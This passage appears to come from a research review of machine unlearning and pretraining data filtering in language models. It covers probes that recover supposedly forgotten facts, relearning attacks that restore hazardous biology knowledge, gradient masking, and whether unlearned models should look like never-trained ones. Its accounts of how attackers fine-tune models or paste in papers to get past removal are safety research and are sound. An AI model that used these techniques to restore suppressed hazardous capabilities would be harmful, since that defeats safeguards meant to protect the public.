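Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes on real models. Each probe replaces the model's last step and turns one layer's activations directly into token probabilities, so it can write out an answer. For each layer, they trained a probe on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest.

- On TOFU, almost all the methods leaked more from their hidden layers than in their answers. The unlearned models came from NPO, SimNPO and RMU.
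- On MUSE news, the unlearned models' own output contained almost none of the articles' wording, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of it. For questions about the news, probes on the last layers beat the models' own answers for every method.
- On WMDP's biology questions, which they turned into questions with free-form answers, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero at the output, yet probes recovered substantial content. RMU leaked far more than its low multiple-choice accuracy suggested.

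The news article about Elton John's stag party is a good illustration. Asked for the year in which a television presenter hosted it, models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Probes at layer 28 of all three gave the right year, 2005. (SAM is a version of NPO that tries to make the result stable under small changes to the weights.)

The RMU result matters because Li and colleagues had used simpler probes that only chose among the multiple-choice options, and RMU did well on that test. Even when a model fails to rank four options correctly, a probe can still generate the answer from its activations.

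Reisizadeh and colleagues did not probe a reference model, so it is hard to say how much of this is memory. A probe for Llama-2-7B has over 100 million parameters, and on TOFU it trains on questions about the same 20 authors that appear in the test. Some of its correct answers could come from that training or from guessing. Probing a reference model would have shown how many.

### Training against the probes

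Their own method, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), makes the probes part of the training. At four chosen layers, probes learn to predict the forget text from the activations as well as they can. The model then changes its weights to make the best probes fail:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\ell_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\ell_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\ell_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big],$$

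where $\ell_f$ is the NPO loss, $\ell_r$ the retain loss, $L_p$ the set of probed layers and $\ell_p$ the total loss of the best probes $\phi^*$. The minus sign rewards the model when the probes do badly. This added about two hours to each training run.

The table gives results on MUSE news, measured by word overlap with the true text.

| Model | Copied text | Forget questions | Copied text after relearning | Forget questions after relearning | Retain questions |
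|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | – | – | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS resists relearning best, but the gains are modest. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim that it cuts copied text after relearning by 61% relative to SAM and question answering by 19%, but their table gives 35% and 10%. They also call its forgetting on TOFU "perfect", but report a score of 13.0, against 26.7 for the original. After relearning on TOFU, PARS tied with plain NPO at 20.4. They didn't test it on WMDP.

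PARS also moves the model away from the reference model in one respect. The PARS paper reports a membership score on TOFU, which falls as the forget text becomes less familiar to the model. The score was −1.8 for the original model, between −3 and −7 for the other methods and −104.6 for PARS. The paper treats lower scores as better, but no ordinary model would find a paragraph about an unknown author that improbable. PARS hides the content better from probes but makes it much more obvious that someone has removed something.

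### What each kind of access adds

The matched Korean model would pass a test of its answers or its token probabilities, at least on text like its training data. An observer with access to activations can run probes, which recovered news facts from models that no longer gave them in their answers. An observer with access to the weights can run a relearning test, which exposed the matched model immediately. Customers can also run that test if a company keeps its weights private but lets them fine-tune the model.

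Passing a relearning test doesn't prove removal either, because the result depends on the test. RepNoise, a method designed to resist relearning, held up in some of Lee and colleagues' tests on WMDP but did much worse in another. Slow relearning is convincing evidence of removal when the model relearns as slowly as a reference model in every test anyone has tried.

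## Whether filtering pretraining data leaves fewer traces

Unlearning has to hide or remove knowledge that a model already has. With data filtering, the developer removes the relevant documents before training the model. The model never learns the content, so it seems indistinguishable from any other model that never learned it.

In the coin game, filtering leaves no detectable trace if the developer applies the same filter before training the reference model, because both models then come from the same distribution and no observer can beat 50%, even with the weights. But real filters miss some documents and remove harmless ones, so a filtered model isn't the same as a model trained on perfectly sorted data. Someone who downloads a model is also more likely to compare it with ordinary models, which have the knowledge, and may notice what is missing.

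### A family of filtered models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a family of models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology. They built the filter from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed technical terms in those papers that rarely occur in general text.
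2. A keyword search flagged every pretraining document with at least two of these terms, 8.42% of the total.
3. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents. A gentler version passed them to a small classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The filtered models repeated some data to reach the same 550 billion total. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues call weak uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 4.96% of the documents instead of 9.36%.

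The table gives accuracy in percent. The multiple-choice column covers the 868 WMDP questions left after removing those that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. On the full set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. In the completion column, the model scores each option separately, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

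| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, completion | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |

The filtered models score at about chance (25%) on the completion test. On the multiple-choice test they score about 35%, well above the range of about 22% to 28% that guessing on 868 questions would produce in 95% of cases. They may be using general biology, leftover documents or hints in the wording of the options. Since even models trained without the flagged documents score above chance, 25% is probably the wrong target for an unlearned model on this test.

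O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This unlearning method trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice accuracy more than filtering did. An observer could use that lower score to tell the circuit-broken model from one that never learned the material, even though the score looks like a sign of better removal.

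Filtering did little damage to general ability. Scores fell 1.7 points on MMLU with the strong filter and rose 7 points on LAMBADA with the weak one. It is hard to see why removing biology papers would help a model finish a story. O'Brien and colleagues released one model per setting, so we can't tell how much of either change is ordinary variation between training runs.

### Signs of suppression

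Two of their tests separate filtered models from circuit-broken ones and need no comparison with an earlier version.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, although the new training data contained nothing about dangerous biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Anyone with the weights can run this test, and a rising score is strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

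O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but the circuit-broken models still failed. This is a safety weakness of filtering, as they note, because a user who finds a dangerous paper can paste it into the prompt. But any competent model can answer a question from a paragraph in its prompt, even if it never learned the subject. If a model can do this for every subject except one, someone has probably interfered with it.

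O'Brien and colleagues got the best protection by combining filtering with circuit breaking, but the combination is easier to recognise than filtering alone because circuit breaking brings back the failure on supplied text. None of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage.

Filtered models also resist relearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which they say is more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared ways of removing biology knowledge from 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to the unfiltered model's loss. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and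 one also trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 92 million.

However, relearning speed is not a clean measure of what a model knows, so slow relearning doesn't prove that a model never learned the content. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) used the released *Deep Ignorance* models to show that the gap in relearning speed between the filtered and unfiltered versions can vanish or even reverse if someone rewrites the weights in an equivalent form that leaves every output unchanged. The runs lasted only 293 updates, so they don't show that filtering's advantage disappears in longer training.

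### What filters miss

Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% at a recall of 98% for O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier. So for every 1,000 documents it flags, 440 are hazardous and 560 are not, and it misses about nine hazardous documents. Removing the 560 leaves gaps in the model's background knowledge, while the nine it misses keep some of the hazardous content in the training data.

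A model can learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 was trained on documents selected for being in English, but it picked up some basic French from the phrase or two that some of them contained.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Anthropic in which they trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data, one filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one not. Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. They call this a reduction of a third, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8. No general test showed a significant drop.

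Their filter left a much smaller gap than the filters in *Deep Ignorance*, and an outsider would hardly notice the gap without the unfiltered model for comparison. The filter also removed less, and we can't tell whether the remaining 5.8 points come from documents it missed or from general science that any model would learn.

Choosing a good filter in advance was also hard. The classifier that did best on their test documents, which were written by a language model, gave slightly worse results when they used it as a second stage on real data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They left the question of how easily fine-tuning undoes the filtering to future work.

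Shilov and colleagues designed a method for the documents that filters miss. Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of the network for hazardous material. In one test model, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each block (heads and hidden units are the components that make up a block). Training then depends on the label of the text:

- Text labelled hazardous updates only the reserved part.
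- Text labelled harmless runs with the reserved part switched off.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. Unlabelled hazardous documents mostly update the reserved part too, presumably because it already handles their subject, so zeroing it also removes most of their effect.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the content to remove. With ordinary filtering, the model learned Spanish quickly if the filter missed a few Spanish stories. Masking limited this much better, though the model was somewhat worse at English. In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model relearned biology as slowly as the one with the stricter filter, but needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

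Masking leaves a trace that filtering doesn't. Anyone with the weights will find a block of zeros in the same place in every layer. The developer could remove the zeros, but a model with 31 attention heads per layer would also look odd. Someone who sees only the model's answers wouldn't notice either trace.

### A gap in one subject

Even a perfect filter leaves a model much worse at the filtered subject than at related ones. Rathi and Radford measured this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

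One study filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document, and the model either doesn't learn from them or sees a placeholder token instead. This removes a medical passage and keeps the rest of the page. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering hurt the model's performance on biology less than removing whole documents did.

The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had the same loss on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. In these experiments, the number of training tokens was proportional to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. By that rule, the token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 20 million parameters, though its general ability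 is close to normal.

The gap also appears in answers to common health questions. Rathi and Radford had another language model grade the answers, and it rated the token-filtered models' answers about four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. Document filtering had a milder effect. A model that has learned almost nothing about an entire field may well be incoherent about it, so garbled answers on a broad subject don't prove unlearning, whereas gibberish about a single author is a clear sign of it.

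*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medicine and compared several methods in one family of models. The table shows results for the largest model, which has about a billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on the correct answers to questions over an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text it took to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

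| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

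Filtering out documents about medicine also reduced the model's knowledge of biology, by about a third as much on this measure, and had almost no effect elsewhere. Applying RMU to the filtered model moved it much further from the unfiltered one, with a loss increase of 4.69 instead of 1.27. Since the filtered model had never trained on most of the medical documents, the extra increase comes from the unlearning method rather than a lack of knowledge.

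The last row shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. Every 50 training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents that the filter removed. The resulting model needs about 20 times as much medical text to recover as a filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi intended this slow recovery, but it makes the model unusual too, because a model that never studied medicine would learn it much faster.

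The number of tokens a filtered model needs to recover depends heavily on the setup. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered after 0.1 million tokens, and Shilov and colleagues' after 85 million. The two experiments differ in model size, training data, subject and the loss the model had to reach, so only comparisons within each experiment mean much.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to the filtered training data. This often raised the filtered model's scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents taught it enough vocabulary to guess better.

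An observer without an unfiltered version of the model can still look for a gap by comparing its scores across subjects with those of other public models. A model that gets 44% on MMLU usually scores higher on virology than the filtered models do. But a gap may be unintentional, since a model trained mostly on computer code or novels would also score poorly on virology. If the developer released an earlier, unfiltered version, the evidence is much stronger because an observer can test both on the same questions.

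Developers often announce that they filtered the data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the documentation for OpenAI's open-weights model, which says the company filtered the pretraining data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the removal of sexual content and sensitive personal information, and plans for filters that target specific harms. O'Brien and colleagues note that no leading developer has said precisely what it removed or how well the removal worked. Even a vague description shows an observer which subject to ask about, but this matters only if the developer wanted to hide the gap.

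### One detector for all three kinds of model

None of these experiments settles whether a detector that recognises unlearned models would also flag filtered ones. Answering that requires applying the same detector to filtered, unlearned and untouched models of the same family, which no published study appears to have done.

*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) comes closest to testing whether filtering leaves fewer traces than unlearning. It ran one detector on a fine-tuned GPT-2, the same model after unlearning, and a model trained only on the retain data. But the detector tests whether a model has seen a particular text, not whether anyone has altered the model. Glarou and Jaggi have all the kinds of model needed for the comparison in one family, but measured only their losses and relearning.

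A detector for suppressed knowledge might not need text from the model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compare a model's activations for a question with and without the names in it. The differences point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't. This separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tried. They used invented authors because they considered it too expensive to train a model without a real subject. But the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model knows the answers. Asking a filtered model and its unfiltered twin the same questions would be a cleaner test.

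The *Deep Ignorance* release already includes the unfiltered model, several filtered versions and circuit-broken copies of both. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Apply RMU and NPO to the unfiltered model, so that the test covers more than one unlearning method.
2. Fine-tune copies of the unfiltered and filtered models on harmless text for the same number of steps, as controls.
3. Ask every model the same questions on hazardous biology, ordinary biology and unrelated subjects. These models have had no chat training, so each prompt needs a few worked examples.
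4. Train detectors on answers, token probabilities and activations to separate the models unlearned with RMU and NPO from the untouched and harmlessly fine-tuned ones.
5. Run them, with thresholds fixed in advance, on the filtered models and on the circuit-broken copies, which played no part in training.

If a detector flags the circuit-broken copies but not the filtered models, it is detecting suppression. If it flags both, it is detecting missing knowledge, and much of what researchers have called a trace of unlearning would also be present in a model that never learned the content.

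The controls are essential. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of released classifiers, used model drift as a measure of incomplete unlearning. The untouched original drifted more than three times as far as the unlearned models, so the researchers had to discard the measure.

The released models aren't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, because there is only one of each kind. The fair detection test for unlearning requires 39 reference models and 40 originals with different random seeds. Training all 79 at the size of Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, which has 113 million parameters, would take less than 1% of the compute used for one *Deep Ignorance* model. Such small models write poorly, though, so the results for text might not carry over to commercial models.

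### The cost, and hazards found later

Filtering takes little compute if the developer does it before training. O'Brien and colleagues' most thorough version, including building the classifier, added 0.83% to the training compute and ran in about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The developer would have paid for the training run anyway.

If the developer decides to use the same filter only after training, the model has to be trained again, which for a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about 120 times as much compute as the filtering. The developer also has to retrain whenever the definition of hazardous content changes or the filter turns out to have missed something, which may become clear only when training is finished. Deletion requests usually arrive after training too, so they can't be included in the original filtering.

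If someone discovers a hazard in a finished model, the developer can retrain the model, unlearn the hazardous knowledge, or distil an unlearned model into a partly randomised one. Distillation takes less compute than retraining but much more than unlearning. Localization during training helps only if the developer reserved part of the network for that subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to localize the knowledge after training in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many subnetworks, or experts, and uses only a few of them to process each token. The method adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes them.

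Separating out knowledge a model already has is much harder than keeping it separate from the start. When the researchers used only Shilov and colleagues' masking rule, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after they had deleted the new experts. The rule keeps new material out of the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them. Even the complete method leaves a good deal of that knowledge behind, so it needs a final clean-up step, which is itself post-hoc unlearning and leaves the traces that come with it.

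A reasonable compromise for a company that trains a new model every few months is to unlearn a newly discovered hazard from the current model and add the subject to the filter for the next one. However, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while but not to remain effective as models become more capable, because attackers can still fine-tune a model or put the missing information in the prompt.

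## Whether indistinguishability is the right goal for hazardous knowledge

Suppose a developer could make a model that nobody, even with the weights, could tell from one that never read about dangerous viruses. Three claims would together make this a safety goal worth pursuing:

- A model that never learned the material is as safe as a model can be.
- If outsiders can see that a developer removed something, attackers know where to look.
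- The closer an unlearned model is to one that never learned the material, the better the evidence that the material is gone.

Shankar and colleagues rely mostly on the claim that a model that never learned the content is safe, while Chen and colleagues worry about what attackers can see. Lee and colleagues call the never-trained model a gold standard, though their own experiments undermine the idea that resembling it proves much.

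### How safe ignorance is

Shankar and colleagues match each kind of unwanted content to the weakest defence that would stop the people likely to exploit it. For copyrighted text, they consider it enough for the model to stop reproducing the text under ordinary prompts, because someone who wants to copy it usually has only prompts to work with. For hazardous knowledge, they require "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, because a determined attacker may have the weights and can train the model further. They reason that an attacker can't extract knowledge that the weights never contained.

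The main objection to this goal is that a model can work out things it never read. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, give the example of a model that has to lose the concept of a tiger. The developer can delete every mention of tigers, but the model still knows what a cat is, and it needs "big" and "striped" to describe zebras. If a user then types that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers. The paper makes the same argument about bombs and general chemistry. The problem applies even to a model that never saw the word "bomb", so no unlearning method can avoid it by imitating such a model more closely.

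*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about school chemistry, from which a reader can derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing all of school chemistry would remove far too much. The paper also gives a real case, an image generator called CommonCanvas, which was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences yet can produce something very like Mickey Mouse. But the training set included people's own photographs of Mickey, for instance from Disney World, so this case shows how hard it is to leave everything out, not that a model can infer what it never saw.

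How much inference matters depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps and the model has to work out each one. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole procedure right about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it gets the whole procedure right about 82% of the time. So never having learned the procedure could be good protection in a weak model but poor protection in a strong one. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at about chance on one hazardous-biology test, which suggests they couldn't infer much, but they had only 6.9 billion parameters.

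The missing knowledge can also come from outside the model. The user can paste in a paper, as in O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts, or a search tool can fetch one. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe but can't follow it. A model could explain the difficult parts, or supply a harmless-looking detail about one reaction, without producing anything the developer would have thought to remove.

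Defenders of the goal can reply that the user still has to find the recipe and recognise that it works, which is probably an obstacle for a novice. That seems right, but it makes the model's ignorance one barrier among several. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to have limits too, because an attacker can split a request into pieces that each look harmless. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer who releases the weights can't impose a filter.

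A filter also has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a system that reliably refuses to show Spiderman needs some component that can recognise him. A model that was never trained on text about a toxin can't recognise that a pasted document is about something dangerous, so it will help with it as readily as with any other text. To block such requests, another part of the system must contain the knowledge, so the system as a whole no longer resembles one that never learned it.

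Never having learned something also doesn't make a model slow to learn it. Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical example in which training excludes a dataset exactly and the model can still recover in a single step. A model with one weight shows how this can happen. Let the weight $w$ start at zero, let $a$ be the hidden answer, and let the loss be $(w-a)^2$. The gradient is $2(w-a)$, so one step of size ½ moves the weight to

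$$w-\tfrac12\cdot 2(w-a)=a.$$

The weight contained no information about $a$ beforehand. The attacker needs a training example that contains $a$, so little is lost if $a$ is a single fact. The loss is greater for a skill, because examples of one problem help the model with others.

A model that never learned the material is therefore much safer than one that knows it, but other models could be even safer. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model resisted relearning for much longer than a filtered one, and the circuit-broken models in *Deep Ignorance* couldn't use a hazardous passage in the prompt. Either property also makes a model easier to distinguish from one that never learned the subject.

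### What a visible removal tells an attacker

Chen and colleagues argue that detecting unlearning helps attackers choose their targets. An attacker with many open-weight models to choose from would narrow the search considerably by identifying those that have gone through unlearning, and could then try to restore the knowledge with further training or jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has no questions about the removed topic, so they tested whether classifiers could detect unlearning from answers about other subjects.

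For a field such as dangerous biology, that assumption seems too generous to the developer. WMDP's questions are public, and some developers announce that they filtered biosecurity data. Shankar and colleagues claim that the use of a particular unlearning procedure is public for every major open model family. This is probably too strong, since O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had said precisely what it removed. But an attacker who wants help with a virus doesn't need a precise list to know what to ask about.

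Even if attackers couldn't tell that a model had been unlearned, the developer would gain little, because they could try retraining it. In Shilov and colleagues' small models, an RMU model regained its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens of training, far fewer than a filtered model needed. An attacker with ten candidate models of this kind could retrain them all with 130 million tokens in total and see which ones recover. Starting from a model whose developer removed nothing would be easier still, if one of similar ability is available. If the best open model is an unlearned one, attackers will probably work on it whether or not they can detect the unlearning.

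Hiding the signs of unlearning also protects hazardous knowledge only if the model still has it. If the removal worked, an attacker who detects it can't get the knowledge from the model. If the removal failed, detecting it gives the attacker a reason to try recovering the knowledge, but the developer's main problem is the failed removal.

The argument for indistinguishability is stronger when the removed item is small and specific. Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a model refuses to explain how to make a certain chemical, its refusal also shows a malicious user which chemicals are worth making. Suppose a user asks about 200 obscure compounds and the model refuses on three. That list of three may not exist anywhere in public. A similar worry led Li and colleagues to build WMDP from proxies for dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. If the model instead answered vaguely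 about the three compounds, as it does about other obscure ones, its answers would not single them out. This works only if the user doesn't have an earlier version of the model to compare it with.

A developer could also hide the three compounds by refusing questions about the whole class, but chemists with ordinary questions would then be refused too. So there is a good case for concealing a handful of specific items, but a poor one for concealing a subject like virology, whose dangers are well known.

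### Resemblance as evidence

Lee and colleagues' model matched an English-only model almost perfectly on Korean text and then relearned Korean quickly, so similar outputs are not good evidence that knowledge has been removed. Similar weights would be much better evidence, but for hazardous knowledge from pretraining there is usually no reference model to compare with. Yu and colleagues found that their results depended on the order of training, and they call for researchers to reconsider the goal of unlearning when a model's training history is unknown.

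A difference between an unlearned model and a reference model that never learned the content isn't good evidence that unlearning failed. The unlearned model might have lost the knowledge completely and still differ because it refuses openly or because further training changed its style. The distance between the two models includes all such differences, and most of it may have nothing to do with the hazard.

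Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, propose testing for the hazard directly. Their tests would check whether the model can rebuild a capability indirectly, for example by assembling a software attack from basic programming concepts. They would also check whether its remaining knowledge combines into something harmful, and whether the removal survives deliberate attempts to reverse it. An evaluator can run all of these tests without a reference model that never learned the content.

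A reference model would still make the results easier to interpret. If an unlearned model scores 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge after some fine-tuning, we need to know what a model that never learned the subject would score after the same fine-tuning. Researchers who can afford to train a reference model therefore have a reason to use one as a control, but it doesn't follow that the released model should imitate the reference model.

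### What imitation costs users and regulators

An unlearned model that has to imitate the reference model cannot disclose that its developer removed its knowledge of a subject, even though this would be true and useful, because nothing was removed from the reference model. Gu and colleagues argue that a made-up substitute misleads users more than admitted uncertainty does, and that this matters most in fields such as medicine and law.

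A laboratory safety officer might ask how long a certain virus survives on steel. A model that never read about this virus may still know its name and its relatives, and may confidently give a figure that is right for one of the relatives. If the model instead said that the developer had restricted the subject, she would look in a manual. Training the model to admit ignorance on every subject, as a developer could do on TOFU, helps only if the model recognises that it doesn't know. Here it may not, because the question looks familiar. The developer knows exactly where the gap is, but a model that imitates one that never learned the content can't warn the officer about it.

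The developer could instead warn the safety officer in the documentation, but attackers could then read there what concealment was supposed to hide from them. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid that but leave the safety officer uninformed. Anyone who wants both concealment and honest disclosure has to decide which users may know about the unlearning.

Unlearning also takes useful knowledge away from legitimate experts. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to spot or avoid similar ones in new code, so keeping a model safe may require some of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. They also note that some information is appropriate for cybersecurity professionals but dangerous for others to have. A single model that never learned this information can't provide it to professionals while withholding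 it from everyone else. A provider could give vetted users a second model that still has the knowledge, but this works only while the provider keeps control of the weights.

Barez and colleagues also suggest that models may respond to unlearning by developing new synthesis routes that are harder to detect. They offer no experiment to support this, and it isn't clear why unlearning would have this effect, but the problem of blind spots doesn't depend on this claim.

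If an unlearned model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the content, regulators can still test what it can do now by asking it hazardous questions and trying to fine-tune it. But they can't use the model to confirm what the developer did. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to ask whether a company took reasonable steps, because perfect results are unachievable. An honest company could show its steps with internal records, so it doesn't need a trace of unlearning in the model.

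Xiao and colleagues warn that stronger and more persistent unlearning could hide a model's origins and information needed to hold people accountable. Suppose a dishonest company trained a model on stolen medical records, then made it look as though it had never seen them and deleted the original. The more convincing the imitation, the less evidence an investigator would find. Xiao and colleagues also mention that someone could use such methods to remove a model's safety training or suppress knowledge that benefits people.

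### Resistance to relearning as the goal

A developer could aim for a model that is hard to teach hazardous knowledge, rather than one that resembles a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues define success as good performance on the abilities to keep and poor performance on the unwanted ones, even after fine-tuning intended to bring them out. They note that this differs from the definition used for privacy. They compare their results with a model that never learned the unwanted ability, but their definition doesn't require the two to be alike.

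Others want models to resist learning hazardous material more strongly than a model that never saw it would. Glarou and Jaggi argue that, since pretraining lays the foundations for useful abilities, it should also make unwanted ones harder to acquire, and that researchers should study the two together. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise aims to make released weights resist later attempts to teach them unwanted abilities. On this view, a model that never learned the material still falls short, because it would learn the material if someone tried to teach it.

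This goal has not been met so far either. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers fine-tuned publicly available unlearned models on WMDP's biology material, keeping the test questions out of the training. None of the unlearning methods prevented recovery once the researchers had searched enough learning rates. The test left out methods without public models, including Shilov and colleagues' gradient masking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to defences that train against only a narrow class of attacks. It suggests training against more varied attacks, or running the defence for longer or during pretraining.

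If resistance to relearning worked, it would also hinder legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory that downloads an open model to train it on virology would face the same obstacle as an attacker. Nobody has a method that stops the attacker but not the laboratory, and it is hard to see how the weights alone could distinguish between them.

### Open refusal

The model can instead decline to answer without pretending to be ignorant. This gives honest users the clearest signal, and recent methods do it fairly reliably. *REDaCT* (2026), a method for models that reason in writing, refused every question in the three TOFU forget sets. Preference optimization towards "I don't know" produced refusals on 74%, 13% and 42% of the questions in those sets. Three methods based on gradient ascent mostly invented details about the fictional authors in the questions. On the two larger sets, more than 92% of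 their answers that didn't leak the truth contained invented content. REDaCT's developers reported these figures, and the questions didn't test dangerous knowledge.

Refusals can spread to neighbouring questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents JensUn, which trains the model to say "No idea" about the forget set. The researchers tested it on 400 retain questions about neighbouring topics, each in its original wording and nine paraphrases. Of the 4,000 answers, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% just repeated refusal words. The rate ranged from 0.5% on space missions to 9.0% on subjects close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. This matters little for trivia, but the topics neighbouring dangerous biology are medicine and public health, where a refusal rate of 9% would be a serious nuisance.

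The larger weakness is that a model can refuse to answer and still have the knowledge. Gu and colleagues require effective forgetting as well as honest refusal. Their test of repeated questions checks whether typical users get a stable answer, and they state that it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks. Someone with the weights can often train a refusal away, so refusal alone suits a model that the provider hosts and monitors.

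### Removal that anyone may notice

A developer could also remove the knowledge as thoroughly as possible, publish what the removal covered, and let outsiders test the result. It wouldn't matter if the model looked altered. This approach would suit the kind of regulation Bogen and colleagues recommend, because an inspector could compare the stated steps with the model's behaviour. Users would also know where the model is unreliable. For a broad subject such as virology, the developer loses little by being open.

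The obstacle is verification. Barez and colleagues report that abilities that seemed gone can return when someone modifies a model or gives it unusual inputs, so a test covers only the attacks people tried. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of slow recovery can't rest only on how little information the weights contain, and must also limit what the attacker's training can do. No such guarantee exists for a large language model. For now, "verifiable" can mean only that independent people attacked the model, failed to recover the knowledge, and reported their methods.

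Developers can pursue several of these goals at once by filtering the data, adding resistance to relearning and having the model refuse openly. Imitating a model that never learned the content is compatible with filtering, which produces a model that has hardly seen the material. But it conflicts with added resistance and open refusal, because each makes the model differ from the one it is meant to imitate.

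### Why privacy is different

For a private person, a sign that something is missing can itself be harmful. Suppose a man asks a provider to delete articles about an old criminal conviction. If the chatbot then refuses questions about him but answers questions about everyone else, an employer can conclude that there was something to delete. Tiwary and colleagues make the general point that detecting a deletion reveals both that the data was there and that the person asked for its removal. The model should treat him exactly as it treats a stranger, as indistinguishability requires.

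The target is also much clearer for privacy. Barez and colleagues call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns identifiable pieces of data rather than a broad capability. Shumailov and colleagues require a match with a retrained model only for privacy. For content regulation, they say unlearning should remove the relevant information, whichever documents it came from. Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction in their position paper, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026). They consider removing hazardous behaviour valuable, but they want researchers to say whether they claim equivalence to a retrained model or only compliance with a policy.

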